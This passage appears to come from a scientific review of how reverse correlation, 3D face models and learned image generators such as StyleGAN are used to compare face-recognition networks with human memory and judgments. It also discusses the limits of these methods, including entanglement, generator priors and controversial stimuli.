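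Later studies of other face-recognition networks reached different conclusions about texture. Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Shape vs. Texture*, swapped the shapes and textures of generated faces and found that four current recognition models tended to favour texture. A conference abstract by Strehle and Tong (2025), *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, reports the opposite for an Inception-ResNet-V1 trained on faces. Given a target face and two alternatives that differed from it in shape or texture, the network favoured shape on 60.4% of front-view trials, compared with 70.1% for people.

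These percentages depend on how much the experimenters changed shape relative to texture, and the two have no common unit. Swapping whole shapes and textures between people at least uses differences of the size that a recognition system has to deal with. Face networks can still be sensitive to shape. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, changed the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, in faces shown to two recognition networks. This altered the networks' descriptions of the faces more than replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's did.

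All experiments with a face model are also limited to finding features that the model can vary. Every face that the Glasgow model generates is an average face plus a mixture of the ways the scanned people differed. If one of those people had a scar, it can appear only as part of patterns that also change the rest of the face, and a mark that none of them had cannot appear at all.

This hardly matters for the network that Xu and colleagues trained, because the face model had produced every difference between the 2,000 people the network learned. It matters much more for a network trained on photographs, which may recognise people partly by their glasses or hairstyle. If the face model does not vary these, the analysis will still produce a map, but one that leaves out something the network relies on.

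One way to look for such gaps is to fit the face model to real photographs, render the fitted faces, and compare the network's score for each photograph with its score for the rendered copy. A much lower score for the copy would mean it lacks something the network uses, or that the rendering itself disturbs the network. Learned image generators can vary more of a picture, but their controls are not labeled with names such as "shape" and "texture".

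## Comparing five networks with people on the same generated faces

The network that Xu and colleagues trained recognised people mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. Such a network might still predict people's answers quite well, and researchers often judge networks as models of human vision by how well they predict those answers. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks that predict people's answers well use the same features as people. They give the example of a person and a network that both recognise a horse in a photograph, although the network has learned only to spot a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set.

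### Judging random faces from memory

The human data came from an experiment that Zhan and colleagues published in 2019. The fourteen participants had all worked at the same Glasgow institute for at least six months. On each trial, a participant saw six random faces from the 3D face model, chose the one that most resembled a particular colleague, and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 1,800 trials for each of four colleagues, or 7,200 in total, over several days.

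The random faces had the colleague's age, sex and ethnicity and differed only in their individual shape and texture. The experimenters left the colleague's scan out of the face model that generated these faces. Any resemblance to the colleague was therefore due to chance, as in the search for a face in white noise, but every picture showed a realistic face.

A short calculation shows how the ratings can reveal a remembered face. Let s be the list of shape coefficients of a random face, measured from the average for the colleague's age, sex and ethnicity, and let t be the same list for the face the participant remembers. If the rating falls with the squared distance between the two, it is

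c − |s − t|² = c − |t|² + 2t·s − |s|²,

where c is a constant. The last term is the same for s and −s, so it has no effect on a linear regression across random faces. The regression weights are therefore proportional to t, which is the way the remembered face differs from the average. Keeping only the best of each six faces changes the size of these weights but not their pattern, provided that the coefficients are independent and equally variable.

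### Five networks and a pixel baseline

Daube et al. trained five networks on generated pictures of 2,004 people, made up of the four colleagues and 2,000 invented people. Each person appeared at three ages, with seven expressions, from nine viewing angles and under nine lighting angles, for a total of about 3.4 million combinations. The networks all had the same encoder, a small ResNet of about ten layers like the one Xu et al. had used, but each had a different training goal.

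| Network | Training goal | Values in the embedding layer |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | Give similar descriptions to pictures of the same person and different ones to pictures of different people | 64 |
| Identity classifier | Name the person | 512 |
| Multi-task classifier | Name the person and classify sex, ethnicity, age, expression, viewing angle and lighting, among other properties | 512 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuild the input picture | 512 |
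| View-invariant autoencoder | Draw the person from the front, whatever the angle of the input picture | 512 |

As a baseline with no neural network, they also applied principal component analysis to the pixels of 18,000 training pictures and described each face by its first 512 components, which accounted for 99.6% of the variation in those pictures. Each component is a weighted sum of pixels, so any linear prediction from the components is equivalent to applying a single template of pixel weights to the picture.

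### Predicting the ratings

The first stage was to predict each participant's ratings from each network's embedding layer. Daube and colleagues call the result a forward model. With the activity for each rated face in the rows of X and the ratings in y, the weights are

B = (XᵀX + R)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where R is a penalty that keeps the weights small. They fitted separate weights for every participant and colleague. Each fit used eight blocks of 200 trials and predicted the ratings in a ninth, with each block taking a turn as the test. They made the same kind of forward model from the pixel components, from the face model's shape coefficients and from its texture coefficients.

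To score the predictions, they sorted the predicted and actual ratings into three bins each and calculated the mutual information between the two sets. The view-invariant autoencoder did best, narrowly ahead of the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the shape coefficients themselves, while the triplet network and the two classifiers did worse. The pixel baseline came close to the autoencoders.

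Some of these gaps are small, and the evidence for them is not strong. Daube and colleagues used a Bayesian model of the scores to estimate the probability that one set of predictions is better than another, where 0.5 means no evidence either way. The probability was 0.75 that the view-invariant autoencoder beat the shape coefficients and 0.86 that the ordinary autoencoder beat the pixel baseline.

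The texture coefficients did not predict the ratings. This agrees with the earlier evidence that people rely more on shape, but it doesn't show that they ignore texture. In the calculation above, if a colleague's remembered skin is close to average, the texture part of t is near zero and so are the texture weights in the regression, even if every departure from that skin lowers the rating. It is unlikely that all four colleagues had such average skin, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The regression may also have had too little data. The face model describes texture at five levels of detail with up to 355 components each, and a regression on all 1,775 would have more weights than trials (1,600).

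A model fitted to one participant predicted that person's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. People evidently remember the same colleague differently, and the fitted weights capture some of those differences.

### How much of the prediction comes from shape

Daube and colleagues then measured the redundancy between predictions of the human ratings from a network's layer and predictions from the shape coefficients. They used a newer measure than Xu and colleagues had, designed to separate shared information from synergy.

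The better a network predicted the ratings, the more of its information overlapped with the shape information. Adding the shape coefficients to either autoencoder's activity did not improve the predictions, so the layers already contained most of the shape information useful for predicting the ratings.

Another test measured how much information about face shape each layer contained, regardless of the ratings. Linear models predicted the position of every point on the face from each layer's activity. The error was largest for the triplet network, smaller for the classifiers, and smallest for the autoencoders and the pixel baseline, which were about equal. In all cases the largest errors were in the depth of the nose and the edges of the face, as expected, because a front view gives little information about depth.

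The size of the layer may explain part of the triplet network's poor result. A linear model with 64 inputs can vary its predictions in at most 64 independent ways, but the face model has 355 shape components. If these components varied equally, the linear model could account for at most 18% of the variation in shape, however the network had been trained. A few components probably account for much of the variation, so the real limit is likely to be higher. Retraining the triplet network with 512 values in this layer would remove the difference in size.

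To see which parts of the face affected the predictions, Daube and colleagues fitted a second regression, from the shape coefficients to each network's predicted ratings. They compared its weights with those from a direct regression of the human ratings on shape. The autoencoders' weights matched the human ones most closely, and the pixel baseline's were again nearly as close.

### Reconstructing the remembered faces

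In the third stage, each forward model did the participants' task by predicting a rating for each of the six faces on every trial and choosing the face with the highest rating. The models had learned only from faces that participants had chosen, but here they also rated the five that the participant had rejected.

Daube and colleagues then used reverse correlation on these choices and ratings, just as Zhan and colleagues had done with the human ones. For each coordinate s_v of each point on the face, they fitted

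s_v = b₀ + b₁r,

where r is the predicted rating. The slopes b₁ show how a face changes as its rating rises, but not how far to go in that direction. They therefore built faces from b₀ + a·b₁ with increasing values of a, the amplification, and took the value at which the forward model's predicted rating was highest. In the original experiment, participants had chosen this value by looking at the faces.

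The ratings rose to a peak and then fell with predictions from the networks. They kept rising with the model fitted directly to shape, because a linear model of shape includes the term 2t·s from the earlier calculation but not the −|s|² term that would penalise an exaggerated face. Activity in the networks' layers does not change linearly with shape, so a linear fit to that activity can still have a peak.

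The face reconstructed from the view-invariant autoencoder was closest to the one reconstructed from the participant's own answers, as measured by the average error in the positions of the points. The correlation between the two shapes, which does not depend on the amplification, was about as high for the ordinary autoencoder. All five networks had smaller errors than the pixel baseline, but only the autoencoders had higher correlations. The reconstructions from people's own answers were the most accurate when compared with scans of the real colleagues.

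A close match at this stage requires only that the layer contains the relevant shape information. Suppose faces vary in three independent shape coefficients and a participant remembers a colleague as (2, 1, 2). If a layer preserves only the first two coefficients, its forward model recovers (2, 1, 0). The cosine of the angle between the two lists, a measure of their similarity, is about 0.75. A layer that preserves all three coefficients gives a perfect match. In both cases, the information about the colleague comes from the participant's ratings, so a network that had never seen the colleague could do equally well.

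### New viewpoints, ages and the opposite sex

All the faces so far had been shown from the front and had matched the colleague's age and sex. For the final stage, Daube et al. used faces that Zhan et al. had shown to 12 other people who knew the four colleagues. They wanted to test whether the recovered features mattered to people who had not supplied them, and whether the forward models would behave like people when the pictures changed.

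From the first group's results, the experimenters had given each point on a colleague's face a number C between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed to an accurate memory of that colleague. They then mixed the colleague's scanned shape G with the average shape A:

F = αC·G + (1 − αC)·A.

Suppose the tip of a colleague's nose stands out 2 millimetres further than average and has C = 1. With α = 1, the new face has the colleague's real nose. With α = 0.33, the tip stands out about 0.7 millimetres further than average, and with α = 1.67, about 3.3 millimetres. A second set of faces used 1 − C instead of C, which exaggerated the points that had seemed irrelevant and left this nose average.

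Each set used five values of α. The experimenters showed every face from the front, from 30 degrees to either side, at age 80 and as the opposite sex. Each image appeared for half a second, and the viewer named one of the four colleagues or chose "other". For faces with a changed age or sex, the viewer identified whose relative it was or chose "other".

People became more accurate as the relevant features grew stronger. This is good evidence that reverse correlation found features people use, because the experimenters changed the features directly and tested a separate group.

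The forward models from the first stage predicted a rating for each colleague, and the colleague with the highest rating counted as the network's answer. The view-invariant autoencoder matched people best overall. It was only slightly better than the ordinary autoencoder on front views (a probability of 0.90), but clearly better on the two side views (0.9995 and 0.97) and on faces of the opposite sex. The model fitted to the shape coefficients matched people better than both autoencoders on the side views, but it received the 3D shape directly, which does not change when the head turns.

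The pixel baseline matched people much less closely than the autoencoders did when the viewpoint changed. For faces shown at age 80, however, it matched people slightly better than the view-invariant autoencoder did, with a probability of 0.99.

The age result matters because the oldest faces in training were 65, so the age of 80 was new to the networks. The simplest method had a small advantage there. The viewpoints were new only to the regression weights. The networks had trained on pictures at those angles, including pictures of the four colleagues, and the view-invariant autoencoder had learned specifically to produce the same front view from every angle, so its success on the viewpoints partly confirms that the training worked.

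The scoring also treated people and models differently. People could answer "other" when a face looked like nobody they knew, but a model always had to name a colleague. This matters most for the weakest versions, which were close to an average face. The comparison would be fairer if the models answered "other" when their ratings fell below a set minimum.

### Why matching recovered features is not enough

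Before the viewpoint changed, the pixel baseline predicted the ratings nearly as well as the best networks did, and the shape weights behind its predictions were nearly as human-like as theirs. On these results, it looked much like a good model of human face recognition.

The previous section's example of four pixels across the edge of a jaw shows how this can happen. Suppose a colleague has a narrow jaw. From the front, a wide jaw gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a narrow one gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A pixel template with a weight of −1 on the second pixel scores these −0.8 and −0.2, so the narrow jaw correctly gets the higher score. If the head turns and the edge moves one pixel to the right, a wide jaw gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) and a narrow one gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The second pixel is now 0.8 in both pictures, so both jaws score −0.8.

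For small changes in shape, we can write the pixels as I₀ + Js, where I₀ is the picture of the average face and each column of J gives the change in the pixels when one shape coefficient increases. A pixel template w then gives the score

w·I₀ + (Jᵀw)·s.

Reverse correlation on front views recovers the pixel template's shape weights, Jᵀw. If these equal the human weights t, the template and a person who judges 3D shape give matching responses, apart from a constant, and reverse correlation recovers the same features for both. When the head turns, J changes to another table K. The person's weights are still t, but the template's become Kᵀw, which may be quite different.

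The difference does not exist for front views, so more trials with them would not reveal it. For example, Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the classification images of VGG-Face and people, but they used a single base face, so the result does not show whether the two would still agree on a face turned to one side. To tell two explanations apart, an experimenter needs to change something that only one of them predicts will matter. Such a test rules out only the explanations that fail it, and testing four colleagues in five conditions leaves many other explanations untested.

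### Fitted models and the networks' own decisions

All the reconstructed faces came from regressions fitted to human ratings, not to the networks' own decisions. This limits what the study can show about the features the networks use.

Suppose a classifier's embedding layer has two units, one that tracks jaw width and one that tracks skin colour. The classifier's own score for a colleague depends only on the skin unit, while a participant's ratings depend only on the jaw. A regression from the two units to the ratings gives all the weight to the jaw unit. Its predictions are therefore accurate, and reverse correlation recovers a human-like jaw from them, even though the classifier itself recognises the colleague by skin colour.

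This example is close to the real case because the identity classifier has nearly the same design, task and training pictures as the network that relied on texture in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The classifier may rely on texture too, even though texture did not predict the ratings and the useful part of its layer overlapped with shape. The test on side views also suggests this gap between a network and its forward model. Both classifiers had learned to name these four colleagues at those angles, but the forward models fitted to their layers matched people less well than those fitted to the autoencoders.

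Daube and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings without fitting any weights. They tried using the distance between the layer's activity for a random face and its activity for a picture of the real colleague, and separately the classifiers' scores for the four colleagues. They report that these attempts failed.

The failure could mean that the networks rely on features that people ignore. A simple distance counts every difference in the layer equally, including differences in texture, while a regression can give those little or no weight. But participants also remembered the colleagues differently, and an unfitted network has no information about each person's memory. It would be fairer to compare its predictions with those made from another participant's ratings than with those of a model fitted to the same person.

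An experimenter could test this directly for the two classifiers by taking the classifier's score for a colleague as the response to each random face and relating it to shape and texture together. The result would describe the features behind the classifier's decision, and comparing it with the human reconstruction would show whether people use the same features. The existing 43,200 faces would be a good start, and a network can score millions more.

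Because an autoencoder outputs a picture, it has no score for a colleague and makes no decision about identity until someone adds a way to read one from its layer. At most, the results therefore show that the view-invariant autoencoder's layer makes the shape information people use easy to extract, and that a linear reading of the layer continues to resemble people's judgments in most of the new conditions. Daube and colleagues suggest that recognising familiar faces may involve a similar viewpoint-independent description of the whole face. Their results are compatible with this, but testing one small network for each training goal gives little evidence about the effect of the goal itself.

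### Later comparisons of training goals

In a letter, *Stimulus models test hypotheses in brains and DNNs*, Schyns, Snoek and Daube (2023) returned to using generative models to test hypotheses about brains and networks. No independent group appears to have repeated the full experiment with the colleagues' faces. The closest later test is *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, described earlier, which compared six training tasks and included two autoencoders.

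Its participants arranged six pairs of faces at a time by how different the two faces in each pair looked, rather than judging faces from memory. For each network, the researchers ranked the same pairs by the distance between the network's representations of the two faces. They used human data to choose which layer of each network to use, but did not fit any weights to those data. They adjusted generated faces to make "controversial" pairs, on which the networks disagreed. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) had earlier applied this approach to face judgments.

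With random front views, no two of the six networks differed significantly, much as the pixel baseline had done about as well as the autoencoders on the Glasgow faces. With controversial pairs, the networks did differ, and the autoencoder trained on generated faces, the nearest equivalent to the ordinary autoencoder in the Glasgow study, was one of the two worst. An autoencoder trained on photographs was among the best on faces from a 3D model, both from the front and at different angles, but not on photorealistic faces from a learned image generator. Across all conditions, both autoencoders did worse than the three best networks.

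These results contradict the success of the Glasgow autoencoders less than they may seem to. To rebuild a picture, an autoencoder has to record lighting, skin colour and much else that may have little to do with how similar two people look. A distance between two descriptions includes all of this, while a regression fitted to someone's ratings can pick out the shape information and ignore the rest. An autoencoder can therefore do well in one study and badly in the other with the same information in its layer. The networks also differed in other ways, and the later study did not include a view-invariant autoencoder.

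According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte describes the same difficulty in models of the brain more generally. Very different networks can seem to fit the data about equally well, and the review examines using controversial stimuli to tell them apart. For the Glasgow networks, an experimenter could make faces on which the view-invariant autoencoder and the pixel baseline disagree, and ask people who know the colleagues to rate them. Scoring both models with and without fitted weights would show how much of the autoencoder's advantage comes from its description of a face and how much from the regression.

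## Replacing the hand-built face model with a learned image generator

The Glasgow face model needed 3D scans of hundreds of people, and it makes only faces. Most of the things classifiers sort, such as bird species, diseased leaves or retinal photographs, have no comparable model. *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* (2024) lists the small number of predefined stimuli as one drawback of reverse correlation in general. An image generator trained on photographs can supply realistic variation for almost any category with enough pictures.

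One such program is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture. The discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, converts the random code into an intermediate code, then converts that into separate settings for each of the generator's layers. Researchers call the space of these settings StyleSpace.

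A diffusion model, the kind behind many text-to-image programs, starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. An experimenter can vary the starting noise or the numbers that represent the description. However, the starting noise can have as many values as the picture, so randomising all of it may take as many trials as randomising the pixels directly.

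With a GAN, the experimenter adds noise to the code instead of the pixels. If G is the generator, z a code, n Gaussian noise with variance σ² and f the network's response, Stein's lemma gives

cov(n, f(G(z + n))) = σ² E[Jᵀ∇f],

where ∇f is the network's slope for each pixel and J records how much each pixel changes with each number in the code. The regression therefore estimates the average effect of coordinated changes such as a wider mouth. A code of 512 numbers needs about 8,200 trials, at the earlier estimate of 16 per value for a graded score, while white noise on a 224×224 colour picture needs 2.4 million.

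### A worked procedure with faces

In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) applied this idea to people's impressions of faces. For each of 2,484 photographs of neutral faces, they found a code, an 18×512 table of numbers, from which StyleGAN2 would reproduce the photograph. This step is called inversion. They used neutral faces because StyleGAN2's training pictures contain so many smiles that the results of earlier tests had come out smiling too.

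The researchers made 300 new faces. For each one, they averaged the codes of ten randomly chosen photographs and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every number in the averaged code. Each participant sorted all 300 faces into "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "neither", or into "masculine", "feminine" and "neither".

The analysis is the familiar subtraction, with codes in place of pixels. If A is the average code of the faces a participant called trustworthy, B the average for untrustworthy and N the average for neither, the reconstructed face has the code

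M = N + C(A − B),

where C sets the intensity. Albohn and colleagues found that the pictures stayed clear for values of C between −8 and 8, and that differences became easy to see from about 4 in either direction.

C has to be this large partly because averaging ten faces shrinks their differences from the overall average by a factor of √10. If we ignore the added noise and assume an observer who judges without error by one direction in the code, A − B is about 1.6/√10, or half, of the standard deviation of real faces in that direction. Setting C to 8 then moves the face four standard deviations from its starting point, further than almost any real face.

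Eleven people took part, but one called every face trustworthy, which left ten to analyse. The reconstructed masculine and feminine faces looked similar across participants, with average correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 between their codes. The trustworthy and untrustworthy faces varied more, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.53. Albohn and colleagues take this as a sign that people agree less about trustworthiness.

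The correlations are hard to interpret because every code M includes a starting face N, which is probably similar for everyone. If N and the amplified direction each supplied half the variation in the codes, the codes of two participants with unrelated directions would still have a correlation of 0.5. Correlating the directions A − B would remove this problem.

Random answers would also produce a photorealistic face. With 300 trials split evenly, chance typically moves A − B by 0.12 standard deviations of the stimuli along each direction, while a consistent observer moves it by 1.6 along the one direction that matters. The chance movements add up across directions, and with about 190 equally variable directions, their combined length would equal that of the template. This error looks like noise in a classification image made of pixels, but the image generator turns it into realistic features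 such as a nose or hairstyle.

The comparison with simulated random responders that Brinkman and colleagues proposed also works with directions instead of pixels. Albohn and colleagues say the critical missing step is validation. They suggest showing each participant faces altered along their own direction and along other people's, to see whether the participant's ratings rise more steeply along their own.

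### Settings that change a classifier's answer

A neural network can replace the human participant, but an ordinary image generator may leave out features the network relies on. To avoid this, Lang and colleagues (2021) trained the generator with the classifier they wanted to explain in *Explaining in Style*. Their system, StylEx, encodes a photograph, attaches the classifier's output to the code, and reconstructs the picture from both. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic or inaccurate pictures, training penalises the generator when the classifier's output for the reconstruction differs from its output for the original.

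A search called AttFind then looks for the settings that matter for a given class. It takes pictures the classifier assigns to another class, raises and lowers each StyleSpace setting, and averages the resulting change in the given class's score. It keeps the setting with the largest average effect, removes the pictures on which that setting had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. AttFind changes the settings systematically rather than randomly, but it has the same aim as reverse correlation.

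Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers that were built on MobileNet, a compact network design from 2017, and were all at least 95% accurate. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images for which adjusting up to ten settings changed the classifier's answer.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
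| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas, because the generator trained without it produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten of the generator's settings was rarely enough to change the classifier's answer, but changing forty did so for 94% of images.

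After seeing animations of two settings, people matched a new animation to the right setting 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. For the age classifier, the leading settings changed skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour.

AttFind discards any setting that raises the score whether it is increased or decreased, as happens with a squared response. It would therefore miss a classifier's reliance on departures from normal in either direction, such as a pupil that is too large or too small. AttFind also starts with single changes, but when none is enough for a particular picture, StylEx can build up a combination one setting at a time. In one example, three small changes together reversed the classification of a leaf.

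Training with the classifier may also lead the generator to add faint patterns that no viewer notices, because it has to make the classifier's output match and such patterns could help. A setting that adds glasses might then also add an invisible pattern, and the pattern could be what changes the score. Adding real glasses to photographs without using the generator would show whether the glasses themselves affect the score.

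An attempted replication supports part of the work. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system around the one trained model that Lang and colleagues had released, and recovered the same leading settings for the age classifier. They also confirmed, in two user studies of 30 people each, that viewers could tell the settings apart. But they could not test whether training with the classifier helps. The original training had taken about a week on eight graphics processors, and their runs on small pictures of 8s and 9s were unstable. In the run they illustrate, the classifier labelled every image an 8 and so gave the generator no useful information. The retina result therefore still rests on the original experiment.

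Later methods use existing generators. *Linking in Style* (2024) uses 5,000 generated pictures to fit a linear map from a classifier's internal activity to the latent code of StyleGAN-XL. An experimenter can then alter a unit's activity and see a corresponding picture. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) looks for directions in the latent code that separate the corrupted digits a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses StyleSpace settings to create test pictures for models, including a classifier that detects glasses.

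### Searching for changes that a network ignores

A network's behaviour also depends on which changes to its input it ignores. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) search for pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference picture while a chosen unit's activation stays nearly the same. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, needs no gradients. It draws a batch of random codes, each made of 4,096 numbers, turns them into pictures and measures the responses. Reverse correlation also uses random variation, but Stretch-and-Squeeze draws each new batch around the codes that did best in the previous one.

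The main test used 77 output units of a ResNet-50 made more robust by training on pictures altered to mislead it. The reference for each unit was a picture that activated it strongly, and the search produced ten variations per unit. Their average distance from the reference was 271, out of a possible 388 for pictures of that size, and the unit's activation fell by 34%. Tausani and colleagues call this drop minor, but it means that the unit still responds to the variations less strongly than to the reference. When they reversed the goals, much smaller changes, with an average distance of 72, silenced the unit.

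They could maximise the difference at a later stage of the network instead of in the pixels. Maximising it in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, whereas doing so in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer, pose or the number of objects. Twenty-five people then tried to name the object in such pictures from 12 options. For the robust network, they did best with the pixel-level pictures and worse with those from deeper layers. For an ordinary ResNet-50, they did best with the deep-layer pictures.

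The pictures for the ordinary network lacked the fine, unnatural patterns that usually appear when researchers search pixel by pixel for the input it responds to most strongly. Tausani and colleagues suggest that their generator strongly biases the search towards natural pictures. The network may therefore tolerate, or respond to, many patterns that this search would never find.

### One setting, several visible changes

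Even a realistic picture can mislead if one number in the code changes several properties at once, a problem called entanglement. Suppose that increasing one number, a, widens the jaw and lengthens the hair by the same amount, while increasing another, b, only lengthens the hair. If a network responds only to the jaw, regression on these numbers correctly gives a weight of 1 to a and 0 to b. But a picture made by increasing a shows a wider jaw and longer hair, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network uses both.

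The experimenter can solve this by measuring the jaw and hair in every picture and regressing the response on both. Because b changes the hair separately, the jaw gets a weight of 1 and the hair a weight of 0. Without b, the two would always change together, and no analysis of these pictures could separate their effects. The regression also works only for properties that somebody has thought to measure.

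The severity of the problem depends on which numbers the experimenter varies. Albohn and colleagues worked with StyleGAN2's intermediate code, which they describe as entangled, and they mention this as a possible reason for the correlations between participants. StylEx uses StyleSpace, where each setting is more likely to have only one visible effect.

*Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) directly measured how well a StyleGAN separates gloss, shape, colour, lighting and artistic style, using a model trained on pictures where these factors were known. For each layer, it calculated the mutual information between the code and each factor after accounting for the others, then subtracted the average obtained with shuffled labels. The factors separated clearly, but this may not carry over to photographs, where properties tend to go together. Older people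 more often have both grey hair and glasses, for example, so training on photographs does less to make a generator encode the two separately.

Gosetti and Jack (2026), in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, argue that the explicit features of a 3D face model avoid entanglement altogether. A 3D model separates shape from texture, but parts of the shape can still change together, as they did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Gosetti and Jack's experiments typically take 1,200 trials per participant.

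### When the generator supplies the answer

The other main failure is that the generator's prior, the distribution of images it has learned, can influence the result. Suppose a generator draws only 3s and 8s, equally often. A classifier uses only one pixel on the left, where an 8 closes its loop, and outputs "3" if that pixel is dark. The pixel is dark in 90% of 3s and 10% of 8s.

Nine tenths of the pictures labelled 3 are then real 3s, so their average looks like a 3. Write m₃ and m₈ for the average 3 and the average 8. If the other pixels vary independently of this one within each digit, the difference between the two piles at those pixels is

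(0.9m₃ + 0.1m₈) − (0.1m₃ + 0.9m₈) = 0.8(m₃ − m₈).

A classifier that examined the whole digit and never made a mistake would give m₃ − m₈, which is the same picture with slightly more contrast. The decisive pixel is the only one that stands out more in the image from the classifier that reads it. With white noise, that pixel would be the only thing in that classifier's classification image.

Shuffling the labels does not expose the leak, because the single pixel does predict which digit the generator drew. The shuffled difference is nearly blank and the real one is not, so the result passes the test. The roughly 100 autoencoder images that gave Borji and Lin recognisable digits have the same weakness.

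A control that does expose this problem is to run the whole procedure, with the same generator, on a classifier known to read only one pixel. If the result looks as much like a 3 as the network's result did, the resemblance is not evidence about the network. To find out what the network does use, the experimenter can then compare only pictures of the same digit, for instance by measuring how the network's score varies with each pixel among generated 3s. For the one-pixel classifier, this comparison cancels out everything except that pixel. In real digits, however, neighbouring pixels vary together, so changing the highlighted pixels directly and recording the score is a useful further check.

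A prior can hide features as well as add them. A generator trained on clean digits would never produce the small x-shaped patch that Borji and Lin planted, so searching its latent space would miss a backdoor that white noise revealed. The retina generator that could produce only healthy eyes had the same limitation, and hand-built models also miss any feature they cannot represent.

### Controlled or natural pictures

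These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about how to test networks as models of human vision. Many researchers rank networks by how well they predict people's errors or brain activity for large collections of photographs. Bowers and colleagues object in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that such collections do not test which features produce the good predictions, and that networks with little in common with human vision may score well on them. In photographs, the features people use usually occur alongside others that could predict the same answers.

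Bowers and colleagues prefer experiments that change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis. In a related article, discussed in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), they borrow from the philosophy of statistics the idea that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. By that standard, predicting ratings of front-view faces was a weak test of the Glasgow networks, because a pixel template nearly passed it too.

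Schyns, Snoek and Daube reach a similar position through reverse correlation. In *Degrees of algorithmic equivalence between the brain and its DNN models* (2022), they distinguish three ways a network can match people. It can give the same responses, give them because of the same stimulus features, and process those features in the same way. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Showing that the features are the same requires a stimulus model that lets the experimenter vary them. Such models are the subject of the 2023 letter by Schyns and colleagues.

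Defenders of networks reply that a theory of vision should work on any picture. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (2023), Golan, Taylor, Schütt and colleagues argue that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make predictions for any input. On this view, the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one, not evidence against networks in general. *Data-driven learning in science and the brain* (2023) adds that Bowers and colleagues do not explain where hypotheses should come from, and proposes studying how a visual system could learn from its surroundings.

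In their response to such commentaries, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. But they reject the demand that every serious model accept images as input, and they hold that models should aim at explanation before prediction. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as explaining, so *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* asks researchers to define "explain" and then specify which part of a model does the explaining.

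Bowers and colleagues have the stronger case when the goal is to find the features a network relies on. If a network relies on jaw width, its output should change when only jaw width changes, and a collection of photographs rarely contains faces that differ in only that way. Photographs are still needed to choose which features to test and to check that the network behaves normally on the controlled pictures. For example, a network may fail on line drawings because it was not trained on any, even if it uses the same features as people do when it processes photographs.

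### Pictures on which models disagree

Many pictures made from random noise or random codes are uninformative because competing explanations predict the same answer to them. For example, two linear observers whose templates have a cosine of 0.9 give different answers to white noise in only about 14% of trials, and the remaining trials do not help distinguish them. The two observers always give opposite answers to a picture proportional to the difference between their templates.

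Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) extended this idea to deep networks in *Controversial stimuli*. They adjusted pictures until two networks confidently assigned them to different classes, for both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. People then judged how likely each class was to be present, and the researchers measured how well each network predicted these judgments. The networks that predicted them best model how the pictures themselves vary, rather than only mapping pictures to labels, but no network fully accounted for people's answers.

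The 2026 review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte covers both selecting and designing pictures on which models disagree, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab. Selected pictures are natural, but the experimenter has to find them among existing ones. Designed pictures can produce stronger disagreement, but they may look like nothing in particular, and then people's answers may reveal little about ordinary recognition. A learned generator can keep designed pictures realistic. Entanglement does less harm here than in reverse correlation, because the experimenter only needs to know which model predicted the answer, not which setting changed it.

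The method can compare only explanations that someone has already turned into models, but reverse correlation can supply candidate explanations. If one analysis suggests that a network recognises a person by the jaw and another suggests the skin, an experimenter can build a simple predictor for each, generate faces on which the two disagree, and record which predictor matches the network's output.
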